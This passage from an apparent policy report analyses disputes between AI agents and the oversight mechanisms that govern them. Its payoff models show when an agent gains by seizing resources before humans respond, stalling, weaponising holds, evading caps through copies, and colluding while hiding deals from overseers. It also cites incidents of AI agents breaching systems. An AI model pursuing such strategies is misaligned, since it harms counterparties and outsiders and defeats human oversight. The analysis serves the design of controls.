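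On the other hand, a law-following agent can make promises that the other side believes. In the earlier lawsuit, where B would obey a ruling against it only half the time, A could expect a settlement between 20 and 40. If B's agent controlled the money and would always obey a court, the range would return to 50 to 70. That would hurt B in this dispute but help it whenever it wanted to be trusted with a contract. The same reliability could solve the commitment problem in the dispute over the computing cluster, where B feared that A would reopen the deal after an upgrade, but only if the upgraded A also followed the law. A's principal might replace it with an agent that didn't.

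Obeying the law also does little good where the law has gaps. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues point out that some acts that are harmless when people do them become harmful when AI systems do them at superhuman speed or scale. For example, booking a few berths and cancelling one is normal business, but a law-following agent might do it ten thousand times in a morning if no rule forbids it.

### Developers as interveners

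A developer can stop an agent without a court order and without finding something the agent could lose. But a developer that controls only one of the two agents gives the other an advantage if it does this. If, in the base case, there is an even chance that A's developer will switch A off as soon as a fight starts, leaving B to take everything, A's conflict payoff falls from 50 to 25. B's rises to 62.5, so B will concede no more than 37.5. The possible deals now give A between 25 and 37.5 instead of between 50 and 75, so A's principal does worse even if the developer never has to act.

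Developers known to stop their agents readily could lose customers for this reason. Two developers might avoid the problem by agreeing to stop both agents at once, so that neither side gains an advantage. Each would have to trust the other not to restart its agent first or let its principal continue with a different model. The commitment problem therefore also applies to this agreement, though the developers, as companies, could put it in a contract.

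A developer may also have its own interest in who wins. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models, TechCrunch reported. Windsurf makes an AI coding tool, and its chief executive said the company received less than five days' notice. OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf stayed in business and encouraged its users to try a Google model.

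No agent had done any harm in that case, and no two agents were in dispute. But it shows that a developer can withdraw a model within days for commercial reasons, and that the customer's loss depends on how good the alternatives are. If B knew that A's developer was about to fall out with A's principal, B would do well to delay any settlement until A was weaker. A could reduce this danger by being able to run on more than one company's model, but that would also make it harder for a developer to stop A when A ought to be stopped.

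A developer that controls both agents can stop a fight between them without favouring either side, and it can impose a split of what they are fighting over. Private information is also less of an obstacle, because the developer may be able to look up how much each agent would lose by fighting instead of relying on what the agents claim.

The two principals might reasonably object to this. Each gave its agent confidential information to use on its own behalf, and each may suspect the developer of favouring the bigger customer. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* describes how a court might treat the company that provides a transactional agent as the customer's legal agent. A company that was the legal agent of both sides in a dispute would have a conflict of interest. Desai and Riedl find that current computer science lacks duties of loyalty and rules on conflicts of interest,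 and they want developers to include both in agents' training.

The developer's contracts may limit its power too. Quoine was an exchange, not a developer, but it had similar control over trades on its system. It could easily cancel B2C2's trades, but it lost in court because it had no right to cancel them. A developer that wants to impose settlements should therefore get both customers to agree beforehand on when it may do so. Otherwise one of the agents may refuse a good offer because it expects a court to reverse the developer's decision.

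### Contracts between agents

The principals of agents that trade with each other can choose an intervener in advance by agreeing to arbitration. Few systems for agents provide for this yet. In March 2026, Legal Context Protocol's *The Problem* counted more than twenty protocols that let agents find services, negotiate and pay, but none that covered what happens when a transaction goes wrong. The count comes from the promoters of a standard intended to fill that gap.

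The American Arbitration Association, a private body, helped create the standard and published two papers on the subject in April 2026. Bridget McCormack, its president at the time, and David Fisher, head of the software company Integra Ledger, wrote the first, which the association summarises in *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce*. They want every transaction to leave a record of who was behind it, on whose behalf they acted, what the parties agreed and how much authority the agent had. A court would need most of these facts to identify an agent and attribute its act to somebody.

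McCormack wrote the second paper with the law professor David Hoffman. According to the association's report in *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, they argue that if companies don't build this infrastructure themselves, courts will fall back on doctrines not designed for autonomous agents, with costly and unpredictable results. The association has an interest in this conclusion because it earns its income from arbitration. But the concern is reasonable, because agents that predict different rulings are less likely to settle.

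The association and Integra Ledger launched the standard, the Legal Context Protocol, in June 2026. Google and IBM are among the founding contributors named in *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026). A company that adopts it puts a file at a fixed address on its website, where other agents can find the terms of a transaction before agreeing to it. A digital fingerprint shows later whether anybody has changed the terms. For more valuable deals, agents can sign the terms, and the protocol also allows links to arbitration and escrow, in which a third party holds the money. The specification and sample code are available. The protocol only provides a record and doesn't determine whether an agreement is enforceable, according to National Law Review's *AAA Launches AI Ambassador Program as Dispute Resolution Enters the Agentic Era*.

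Two drafts go further and set out how to decide a dispute. Both are on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards but lets anyone submit a draft. The *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (2025) was due to expire on 17 April 2026. Stone's *ADRP* (2026) is more detailed, and he developed it with the help of a panel of nine AI agents. Its first version, from April 2026, was marked as intended to become a standard, but the September version is only informational.

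Under Stone's scheme, an agent can flag a problem, but only its principal can file a dispute. Software settles questions such as whether a record has been altered, and arbitrators settle questions such as whether the work was good enough. Panels of AI arbitrators decide cases worth up to $1,000, normally within four hours, and humans decide larger ones. The buyer's money stays in escrow until there is a ruling, which makes the ruling much easier to enforce because the losing side never has to hand anything over. However, the escrow covers only the price of the transaction, not any wider damage.

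In Stone's example, an agent books a $250 hotel room in Portland, Maine, for a customer who wanted Portland, Oregon, but hadn't named the state. The arbitrators return $175 to the customer, who also loses half of a $25 filing fee. If both sides had foreseen this outcome, the customer would have accepted any refund above $162.50 and the hotel would have paid up to $175, leaving aside the arbitrators' own charge. The $12.50 between those figures is only 5 per cent of the room's price, so, as with cheap litigation, a small disagreement about the likely ruling would be enough to prevent a settlement.

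The draft is inconsistent about what happens if the arbitrators miss their deadline. In one table the buyer gets a refund, but the text recommends holding the money and appointing a new panel. The recommendation is safer because an automatic refund would give buyers a reason to overload the arbitrators. Stone requires a 90-day pilot before general use and warns that a court may not enforce the arbitration agreement.

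Existing dispute procedures were designed for human customers. A cardholder who disputes a payment can get the money back through a chargeback unless the merchant proves that the cardholder authorised it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in 2025 that there was no accepted way to prove this when an agent had made the payment, and expected many merchants to block such payments. If a merchant accepts one without proof, the buyer can threaten a chargeback that will be hard to contest.

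None of these schemes would currently cover the dispute over the port's berths, because the two freight companies have no contract with each other. But the port could make arbitration a condition of using its reservation system, and require each booking agent to deposit 30 from its own budget for berths. An arbitrator would award the deposit to the port if the agent made fake bookings. The port would have no trouble collecting the money or finding a liable party, and the loss would matter to the agent even if it didn't care about its principal's finances. If the port identified the culprit only 80 per cent of the time, the expected penalty would still be 24, well above the 12.5 needed to make A cautious.

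## What agents can gain before humans respond

Response delay is the time between an agent's harmful act and an intervener's effective action. Many of the earlier examples left it out by assuming that the intervener acts before any damage is done. AI agents can act in seconds, while governments, courts and developers usually take much longer, so an agent may do better to take what it wants and accept the penalty later. In the port example, the deposit makes a fine easy to collect, but an arbitrator may need days to award it, and the agent that made the fake bookings can use the berths until then.

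### What the delay consists of

To respond to a harm, somebody has to detect it, attribute it to an agent, decide what to do and carry out the decision. In the port case, suppose B's dispatcher notices after 10 hours that its berths are gone. Tracing the bookings to A takes another 20 hours, the port authority needs 40 to decide that the bookings broke its rules, and cancelling them takes 10, so the response delay is 80 hours.

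Stopping the harm may not require all four steps. The port could freeze suspicious bookings without knowing who made them, although it would have to identify someone before fining them.

Stopping an agent can be harder than it sounds. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places where somebody could halt a running agent: the AI model, the agent's connections to outside tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the electricity supply. Different companies usually control these, and halting the agent at one may leave it active at another. If agent A's developer stops the model, the reservations A has already sent may still go through. If the port closes A's connection, A's program may find another route.

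The decision to stop an AI system may also take longer because nobody knows who has the authority to make it. Perez examined forty laws, policies and company frameworks on AI. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when the system may start again.

### When acting first pays

Suppose A gains *g* an hour for a delay of *T* hours. An intervener responds with probability *q*, takes back a share *r* of the gain and imposes a fine *F*. Acting costs A an amount *c*, whether or not anybody responds. Acting first pays if

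*gT*(1 − *qr*) > *qF* + *c*

The left side is the gain A expects to keep, and the right side is the expected fine plus the cost of acting. If A gains 1 an hour, the chance of a response is 0.8, the fine is 20 and acting costs 2, the right side is 16 + 2 = 18. If a response recovers half the gain, A keeps 60 per cent of it on average, so A profits from acting first once the delay exceeds 18 / 0.6 = 30 hours. If a response recovers everything, A keeps 20 per cent on average, because there is a one in five chance that nobody responds, and the delay must exceed 18 / 0.2 = 90 hours.

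The table shows how long the delay must be for acting first to pay when one number changes.

| Change | Half the gain recovered | All of it recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 hours | 90 hours |
| Fine of 40 | 57 hours | 170 hours |
| Chance of a response 0.9 | 36 hours | 200 hours |
| Chance of a response 0.2 | 6.7 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Gain of 10 an hour | 3 hours | 9 hours |
| Gain of 0.2 an hour | 150 hours | 450 hours |

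A more reliable response matters most when the intervener can recover everything an agent has gained. If the intervener were also certain to respond, the agent would never benefit from acting first, however long the delay. An agent that can gain ten times as fast needs only a tenth of the time to gain the same amount.

The condition includes only what A gains up to hour *T*. If nobody ever responds, A might continue until it has the whole prize of 100. A one in five chance of that is worth 20, which is more than 18, so A would then do better by acting first, however quickly interveners normally arrived.

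A 0.8 chance of a response may be too high. Perez had language models from two rival companies classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis, nothing had stopped the system. With a 0.2 chance of a response, acting first would bring a net gain after about seven hours. But these incidents include deepfakes and biased decisions, few involved agents, and the owner of a system that nobody stopped may still have been fined. More autonomous systems were also stopped more often. The figure is a reason to doubt that interveners usually respond, but it isn't an estimate of *q* for disputes between agents.

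### What the other agent must offer

Suppose A has no legal claim to B's berths and would otherwise get nothing. If the delay is 80 hours and the port would recover half of A's gains, acting first is worth 0.6 × 80 − 18 = 30 to A, where 18 is the expected fine plus the cost of acting. B would lose the 48 that A expects to keep. B would therefore pay up to 48 to keep its berths, and A would accept anything above 30. Each extra hour of delay raises both limits by 0.6, so the gap between them stays at 18. With a delay of less than 30 hours, A would lose by acting, so B can ignore the threat.

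A would also spend up to 0.6 for each hour it could add to the delay, for example by making the bookings through accounts that are hard to trace. A therefore has partial control over the response delay.

If B pays A, A can still make the same threat next week. B can reduce this commitment problem by paying in instalments that end if A takes any berths.

The agents may also disagree about the delay. Suppose A expects a delay of 80 hours because it has noticed that the port's staff review bookings only twice a week, while B expects 20. By B's estimate, A would keep only 12 and lose money overall, so B offers nothing and A acts. Publishing response times could prevent this if the port responds quickly, but would only strengthen A's demand if the port is slow.

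The situation is worse when either agent can take the other's share and the victim can't take it back in time. Suppose they have divided a prize of 100, and the intervener would recover half of whatever one took from the other. If the delay is more than 30 hours, an agent gains by acting first when the other holds more than 30. At least one of the two shares must be more than 30, so every division gives at least one agent a reason to act first. With an equal split and a delay of 50 hours or more, whichever agent acts first gains 12. Fearon described the same commitment problem between states when attacking first is an advantage. If the delay were less than 30 hours, neither agent would gain by acting first.

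### Stalling for a ruling

An agent that expects a ruling in its favour, by contrast, has reason to turn down a deal and wait. Suppose A expects a court to give it 70, each hour of waiting costs it 0.2, and B offers 50. A does better by waiting only if the ruling will come within 100 hours. So a faster court can make stalling more attractive, even though it makes seizing the prize less attractive.

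If B also expected A to get 70, B could end the stalling with a better offer. When a ruling is due in 50 hours, waiting for it is worth 60 to A, so B would gain by offering slightly more than 60. But suppose B expects the court to give A only 45. If B also loses 0.2 an hour by waiting, it will offer no more than 55, and A will wait. As in the settlement model, A and B fail to agree because they expect different rulings.

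An agent that already holds what is in dispute may stall even if it expects to lose. If B holds berths that belong to A, and they earn 1 an hour, B gains 1 for every hour the ruling is delayed, unless the court will make it repay those earnings. An agent can also stall more easily than a person, since it can propose amendments for weeks without getting tired or charging by the hour.

An interim measure is a temporary order or automatic halt that keeps things as they are until a decision, and it determines who benefits from the wait. When LinkedIn blocked the company hiQ from collecting data from its site, hiQ obtained an interim order against the block, and an appeals court upheld that order twice. In November 2022, more than five years after the dispute began, a court upheld LinkedIn's contractual ban on collecting the data, and hiQ then agreed to stop permanently. The interim order had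 protected hiQ for much of that time, even though hiQ eventually lost.

Stalling can continue after a ruling. Perez describes a court order that required Apple to let apps link to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on purchases made through them and added a warning screen that the court found was meant to discourage buyers. The court held Apple in contempt in April 2025, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear Apple's appeal.

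### How long real responses take

A full trial or arbitration is far too slow to meet either threshold in the example. In a 2017 study for the American Arbitration Association, the consultancy Micronomics found that cases in American federal courts took 24.2 months on average (about 17,700 hours) to reach trial, while arbitrations took 11.6 months (about 8,500 hours) to reach an award. The figures are old, but both procedures could be many times faster and still take longer than 90 hours.

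Emergency procedures are much quicker. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side, sometimes on the day of the request, and the order normally lasts up to 14 days. Under the 2021 rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, an emergency arbitrator had 15 days to issue an order. Either procedure starts only after the victim has noticed the harm, found somebody to act against and prepared a request.

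A regulator with clear authority can act within days. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, the second of the model to do so. China grounded the model the next day and the United States did so on 13 March, before investigators had established the cause. The United States did not lift its ban until November 2020.

Laws on reporting AI incidents allow more time than the 30-hour threshold. According to Perez, California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and from January 2027 New York will allow 72 hours. EU limits range from 2 to 15 days. These rules cover only serious incidents, so a quarrel over berths would probably not have to be reported.

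The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows how different the stages can be. American share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The two market regulators reported in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* that a large automated order to sell share-index futures had added to the selling in an already nervous market. At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in those futures for five seconds, and prices then began to recover.

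Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier level. Trades at slightly less extreme prices stood, so the cancellations reversed only some of the losses. American authorities took until April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, to charge a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to it by placing large orders that he intended to cancel, much as A might do with reservations at the port.

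In June 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission approved automatic five-minute trading halts for individual shares whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Nobody had to establish who caused the movement or whether it was justified. The regulator had already decided when trading should stop, so computers could detect the movement and halt trading themselves.

Published sources give dates for two incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted harmfully, though neither was a dispute between agents. Most of the dates for the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and the press coverage of it, and Perez gives the date of OpenAI's announcement. For the breach of the Australian Medicare portal, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents tabled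 in parliament, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports the public announcement.

| Incident | Act | Discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By Hugging Face, no later than 16 July; OpenAI identified its own agents on 20 July | By Hugging Face on 16 July; by OpenAI on 21 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By OpenAI, no later than 12 August | To the agency on 10 September; to the public on 24 September |

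Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* dates the Medicare act to 18 June, probably because of the time difference. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and another 29 before it told the agency. Its email then went unread for about 35 hours, longer than the 30-hour threshold in the example.

### Holds, escrow and limits set in advance

If humans can't respond faster, a rule can keep the agent's gains from becoming final until humans have had time to respond. Perez proposes a mandatory delay for certain actions, during which a transfer would not settle, for example, or a deletion could be undone. He would limit the delay to actions whose possible harm justifies it and make exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly recommends clearance periods, during which principals can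 intervene before a transaction between their agents takes effect.

A clearance period increases the share of the gain that an intervener can recover, without shortening the response. Suppose A's gains arrive as payments that become final after 48 hours, and the port responds after 80. The port can cancel the last 48 hours of payments, but recovers only half of the 32 hours of payments that have already cleared. A expects to keep 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 80 = 28.8, which is 10.8 more than the expected fine and the cost of acting. To deter A, the clearance period would have to last at least 75 hours, almost as long as the response takes.

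The default outcome when no human responds matters as much as the length of the hold. During a clearance period, the transaction goes through if nobody responds. Under *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that make payments, an action outside the agent's policy instead waits for a human and fails if nobody answers before a deadline, 30 minutes by default. If the human is inattentive, the principal loses a deal, but a harmful payment doesn't go through.

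Escrow, as in Stone's scheme, removes the gain from acting early. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes a version in which an evaluator checks the evidence that an agent has done its work before the escrow pays out or refunds the fee.

The same idea could work for a disputed asset. If the port let B use the berths but made it pay 1 an hour into escrow until the ruling, B would gain nothing by stalling, and A would gain nothing by seizing berths on the same terms. Putting the berths themselves in escrow would be worse, because they would sit idle until the ruling and the lost time could not be recovered.

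A limit set in advance works even before anybody has detected a problem. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose that the responsible person write an agent's rules in advance, and that software check each act against them before it happens, then allow it, refuse it or refer it to the person. They compare this to an investor who decides beforehand the prices at which to buy and sell shares. At the port, a cap on new reservations that reduced A's gain from 1 to 0.2 an hour would raise the two thresholds from 30 and 90 hours to 150 and 450.

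Rules of this kind restrict only the behavior their author anticipated. In an example from Blycha and colleagues, an agent with a spending ceiling and a list of approved trading partners could obey both rules and still mislead customers about prices. An agent could also get around a cap by dividing its bookings among copies of itself. Blycha and colleagues propose a total limit for an agent and all its registered copies, but this would work only if the port turned away unregistered ones.

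One proposal would speed up the last step of a response by giving each agent a digital credential that expires. Other companies refuse to deal with an agent whose credential has expired or been revoked. If credentials last 24 hours, a company that never hears of a revocation will still stop dealing with the agent within a day. Expiry limits only the time needed to carry out a decision, so if credentials renew automatically until somebody objects, A can go on taking berths for as long as nobody notices.

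Perez discusses a stricter version for computer chips, which would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renewed their authorisation. A real check at each renewal would limit the whole delay, not just the last step. The check would still depend on who decides and what evidence they have.

Blycha and colleagues have not yet tested their design and list empirical validation as an open question. Some early evidence suggests that software can at least detect harm in time. In a 2026 study that Perez cites, Dhodapkar and Pishori report that a simple monitor caught 94.7 per cent of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. That would leave time for an automatic hold, although relying on such monitors means using AI systems or other software as enforcers. The monitor's usefulness would also depend on how often it flags harmless behaviour.

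### False alarms and holds used as weapons

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if harmful acts are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 bookings at the port are fraudulent. A monitor that flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent bookings and 1 per cent of the honest ones would hold 90 fraudulent bookings and 999 honest ones, so more than nine in ten holds would delay an honest customer. The port's staff would probably start approving held bookings without looking at them. Blycha and colleagues warn that a high volume of reviews can make approval reflexive.

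Other stopping systems have had similar problems. On 24 August 2015, automatic rules, which had replaced the first halts on individual shares, stopped trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. The halts made some funds hard to price, because traders need current prices for the shares a fund holds. Perez notes that one British rail operator recorded 219 malicious uses of passenger alarms in 2018, causing more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

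A stop can also do damage that outlasts it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the American government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the ban for treating every rig as equally dangerous, and the government imposed another with the same effect. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

An agent in a dispute may raise a false alarm on purpose. Suppose B can have A's bookings frozen for 40 hours by filing a complaint, which costs B 2. Each hour of the freeze costs A 1 and earns B 0.5 from serving A's customers. A baseless complaint then gains B 20 − 2 = 18 and costs A 40, so B can demand between 18 and 40 for not filing it.

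The port can prevent this by requiring a bond from anyone who files a complaint. If B would forfeit a bond of 25 whenever the port found the complaint baseless, and the port would discover this 80 per cent of the time, B would lose 2 on average by filing. American federal courts generally require similar security from anyone who asks for a temporary order, to compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrong. But a small company with a good case may not be able to afford the bond, and could lose it if the port makes a mistake.

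Opponents might also exploit the rules meant to protect human reviewers. In Blycha and colleagues' design, the software narrows what an agent may do or requires a second approver if the agent refers too many decisions to a human. B could send A many unusual offers that A's agent has to refer, so that the software restricts the agent just before an important auction. Wrongly narrowing an agent's authority can also put its principal in breach of contract, so Blycha and colleagues want both parties to agree in advance how far the narrowing can go.

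An agent can lose resources when its action is held for human approval, even if the human refuses. *Right to History* (2026) describes a system for controlling and recording what agents do, in which a rejected or expired request uses up 20 per cent of the resources reserved for the action. This discourages an agent from overwhelming its human with requests, but an opponent able to provoke such requests could use up the agent's budget. The paper leaves to future work how agents might exploit this rule.

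Limits set in advance can also become a bargaining tactic. In the base case, where any split that gives A between 50 and 75 is better for both than a fight, A's principal could forbid its agent to accept less than 65 without approval. If the berths go to somebody else at midnight and A's principal is asleep, B has to give A at least 65 or lose the deal. But B's principal can also forbid its agent to give A more than 60 without approval. The agents then miss a deal that both humans would have approved. They could avoid this if the port held the berths overnight while both principals considered a provisional deal.

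## When both agents prefer to keep the intervener out

Both agents sometimes do better if no intervener learns of their dispute. In the base case, the prospect of heavy fines led A to make a demand that B was sure to accept. Such fines also give the agents a reason to settle before anyone notices and to say nothing afterwards. Whether this is harmful depends on who, if anyone, the deal leaves worse off.

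Suppose A and B both want the Tuesday berth, and they agree that A will take Tuesday and B will take Thursday. Nobody else pays more or waits longer, and the port doesn't have to decide who gets Tuesday. Similarly, a settlement before trial often saves the court from having to decide a case, without making anyone else worse off.

Keeping a dispute private can harm outsiders even when the settlement is fair. Suppose the dispute began when A found a fault in the reservation system that let it cancel B's bookings. A compensates B, neither tells the port, and a month later a third company loses its berths through the same fault. The port could let agents settle on any terms but require them to report the fault. Few would report faults, though, if the port fined everyone who did.

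### The diamond traders' private courts

Some groups keep nearly all their disputes out of court. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, studied diamond traders, mainly the 2,000 members of New York's Diamond Dealers Club. They can make a binding deal with a handshake and a few customary words. Each member agrees to take any diamond dispute with another member to the club's arbitrators, and the club can fine or expel a member who sues instead.

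About 150 disputes a year reached the club. Bernstein estimates that 80 to 85 per cent ended in compulsory conciliation, though she also reports 30 to 40 judgments a year, which implies a slightly lower rate. The arbitrators give no reasons, and the club keeps the dispute secret as long as the loser pays promptly. If the loser hasn't paid within ten working days, the club posts the member's picture and tells the other diamond exchanges in a worldwide federation of twenty. This can put a dealer out of business almost at once, because the trade depends on credit and reputation.

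The dealers complained mainly that courts were slow and awarded too little. A lawsuit in New York could take three years, and the winner received interest but usually not the profit it could have made with the money. The club's arbitrators had to decide within ten days of a hearing, and they could add a penalty. In one case, they ordered a dealer who had wrongly accused another of theft to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to charity.

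The club still relies partly on the state. New York courts uphold the members' agreement to arbitrate and will enforce an award if the winner asks. Winners rarely need to ask, because a loser taken to court would suffer the publicity and owe another 15 per cent for legal expenses.

Bernstein notes that secrecy benefits insiders by keeping out competitors and helping to ward off regulation. But it can leave diamond dealers without useful guidance. When a new treatment made flaws in diamonds invisible, the arbitrators imposed only a very small fine on a seller who hadn't disclosed the treatment, because he couldn't have been expected to know about it. They intended to be much harsher in later cases, and one of them wanted to publish an opinion saying so. Many other exchanges had begun to publish the principles behind new rulings without naming the parties, which preserves most of the privacy.

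A group that can exclude a dealer for not paying can also exclude one who has done nothing wrong. In 1951 the club faced an antitrust suit over its refusal to deal with Germans after the Second World War.

Booking agents could have a similar system if they all refused to trade with any agent that ignored an award. But a company can relaunch an excluded agent under a new name more easily than a dealer can change identity, so the exclusion would have to apply to the company or to a certificate that it can't easily replace.

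### When a hidden deal holds

Collusion is cooperation between competitors that benefits them at the expense of outsiders. Suppose the port auctions its berths, and A and B agree not to bid against each other. This saves them a combined 40 at the port's expense. The port has a 0.2 chance of discovering the deal on its own after the auction. If it does, it fines each agent 60 but can't recover the savings.

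Let *x* be an agent's share of the savings, *d* the chance of discovery and *F* the fine. Each agent could also report the deal before the auction. It would then lose *x* but gain *b*, for example by winning more berths once the port has banned its partner. Without leniency, it would also pay the fine. Both agents stay silent if, for each of them,

*x* − *dF* ≥ *b* − *F*

If the agents share the savings equally and *b* is 10, each gets 20 − 12 = 8 by staying silent and 10 − 60 = −50 by reporting, so neither reports. They could also divide the savings unequally, as long as each gets at least 12 to cover its expected fine.

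Now suppose the port waives the fine for the first agent to report. Reporting is then worth *b*, so an agent stays silent only if

*x* ≥ *b* + *dF*

Each agent now needs at least 10 + 12 = 22 to stay silent. Together they need at least 44, which is more than the deal is worth, so no division of the savings gives both enough.

The table shows how this depends on the rule and on the other numbers.

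| Rule | Share each agent needs | Both shares | Can a deal worth 40 hold if the agents trust each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leniency | 12 | 24 | Yes |
| Half the fine waived | 12 | 24 | Yes |
| Whole fine waived | 22 | 44 | No |
| Whole fine waived, chance of discovery 0.1 | 16 | 32 | Yes |
| Whole fine waived, nothing else to gain by reporting | 12 | 24 | Yes |

Leniency therefore works best when there is also a real chance of discovery by other means. If confessions kept the port's investigators so busy that this chance fell to 0.1, the deal could hold again.

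Distrust may break a deal even where the table shows that it can hold. In the last row, with equal shares, silence is worth 8 to B and reporting is worth nothing, so B stays silent if it is sure that A will too. But if A reports first, B loses its share and pays 60. If each has an even chance of being first when both report, B does better by reporting when it thinks there is more than a 21 per cent chance that A will report. Without leniency, B would pay the fine even if it reported, so distrust would give it no reason to report.

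With a heavier fine, it takes less distrust to break the deal. If the port never discovered anything by itself, a fine of 60 would lead B to report once it thought A was more than 40 per cent likely to report. A fine of 150 would lower that threshold to 21 per cent.

In a laboratory experiment on cartels, described in *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson, Le Coq and colleagues found that when the first person to report got immunity, a high fine strongly deterred collusion even with no chance of outside detection. They attribute this mainly to participants' fear that their partners would report them. Without immunity, the chance of detection and the expected fine mattered more. Participants also used reports that carried low fines to punish partners who had cheated on the cartel, so such reports can help to hold a cartel together.

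In deciding whether to report a deal, an agent should count only the share of the gains it still expects to earn. Near the end of a long-running deal, little is left to earn, so each agent has reason to report, keep what it has already saved and avoid a later fine. An agent that foresees this may want to report sooner. For example, if a company announces that it will replace its booking agent next month, the agent's partner has reason to suspect that the agent will report the deal.

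### Leniency against human cartels

The American policy guarantees that the first company to confess to a cartel will not face criminal prosecution. Many other countries have similar programmes. In the European truck cartel, the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel.

It is hard to measure how well leniency programmes work, because nobody can count the cartels that remain hidden. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used a model of cartel behaviour to infer changes in detection and deterrence from the cases that American authorities brought over 20 years. If leniency both exposes existing cartels and deters new ones, discoveries should rise at first and then fall. Miller's results were consistent with both effects. Brenner (2009) found no evidence that the European Commission's 1996 programme made collusion harder, but his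 data ended in 2003, soon after an important revision to the programme. Laboratory experiments generally find that people form fewer cartels under leniency, though in some experiments the cartels that do form charge higher prices.

Applications for leniency fell by 58 per cent in OECD countries between 2015 and 2021, according to the OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023). One possible reason is that customers can sue a company that confesses, even if it is immune from fines. In the port example, suppose each agent would owe 15 in damages once the deal became known. Silence would then be worth 20 − 0.2 × 75 = 5 to each, and reporting would be worth 10 − 15 = −5 even with the whole fine waived, so the deal could hold again.

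But an OECD column published by Competition Policy International (2022) found that this explanation only partly fits the record. Applications fell faster in several places that had recently introduced such lawsuits, but they also fell sharply in the United States, which had allowed the lawsuits for much longer.

Leniency applications have since recovered, with OECD (2025) counting 383 in 2023, the most since 2016. Neither the earlier fall nor the recovery shows by itself whether leniency is working, since a fall in applications could mean fewer cartels or fewer confessions. But competition authorities still depend on confessions. All three British cartel cases in 2025 and two of the European Commission's three began with a confession, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement*.

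### Adapting the measures to AI agents

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, sorted the measures people use against collusion into five groups and proposed a version of each for AI agents. Their paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments.

| Measure | Use among people | Proposed version for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, bans from public contracts, prison | Penalties in training, loss of tools, exclusion from a market |
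| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first to confess, rewards for informers | Immunity for the first agent to hand over its records, separate agents rewarded for detecting collusion |
| Monitoring and auditing | Statistical checks on prices and bids | Complete logs, overseer agents, random audits |
| Market design | Sealed bids, less published price data, new competitors | One-shot bids, delayed information about rivals, a mix of different models |
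| Governance | Independent monitors, rotation of staff | Documentation, overseers independent of developers, staged release, a human power to shut agents down |

Some of these measures directly affect the conditions under which both agents stay silent. Sealed bids, for example, let one member of a cartel undercut the others and win a contract before they notice. Other researchers have tested sanctions on language-model agents in simulated Cournot markets, where firms choose how much to produce.

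Leniency is harder to adapt. An agent might file false reports against its competitors, and Idowu and colleagues point out that an overseer may struggle to check a report based on the agent's own opaque reasoning. An agent that has been caught could return as a slightly modified model with a clean record. If informers are rewarded, agents could also collude and take turns reporting each other. If the port paid an informer 80 and fined its partner 60, the pair would gain 20 each time. The reward should therefore be smaller than the fine.

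Leniency also depends on the agents distrusting each other, and two copies of the same model may distrust each other less. If each copy expects the other to reason as it does, it may be confident that neither will report. This is speculation, but it is another reason to prefer a mix of models. Idowu and colleagues cite a study by Keppo and colleagues in which more agents, and more varied ones, reduced collusion among language-model agents.

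A more basic difficulty is that an agent may have learned to keep prices high without anything resembling knowledge of a deal, in which case it would have nothing to confess. Its principal might still detect this from the records, so the port could offer immunity to companies that report their own agents. But a company that profits from the high prices has little reason to look for the cause unless it fears that someone else will report first.

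### Do pricing agents enforce their cartels?

High prices alone don't show that agents are colluding. In a cartel, each member keeps its price high because the others would punish it for cutting. Tran and Yu (2026) devised a test for such punishment in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* They copy a simulated market while it is running and force one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10 per cent for one period. They then compare how its rival behaves in the copy and in the original. Both versions use the same random draws, so any systematic difference comes from the cut.

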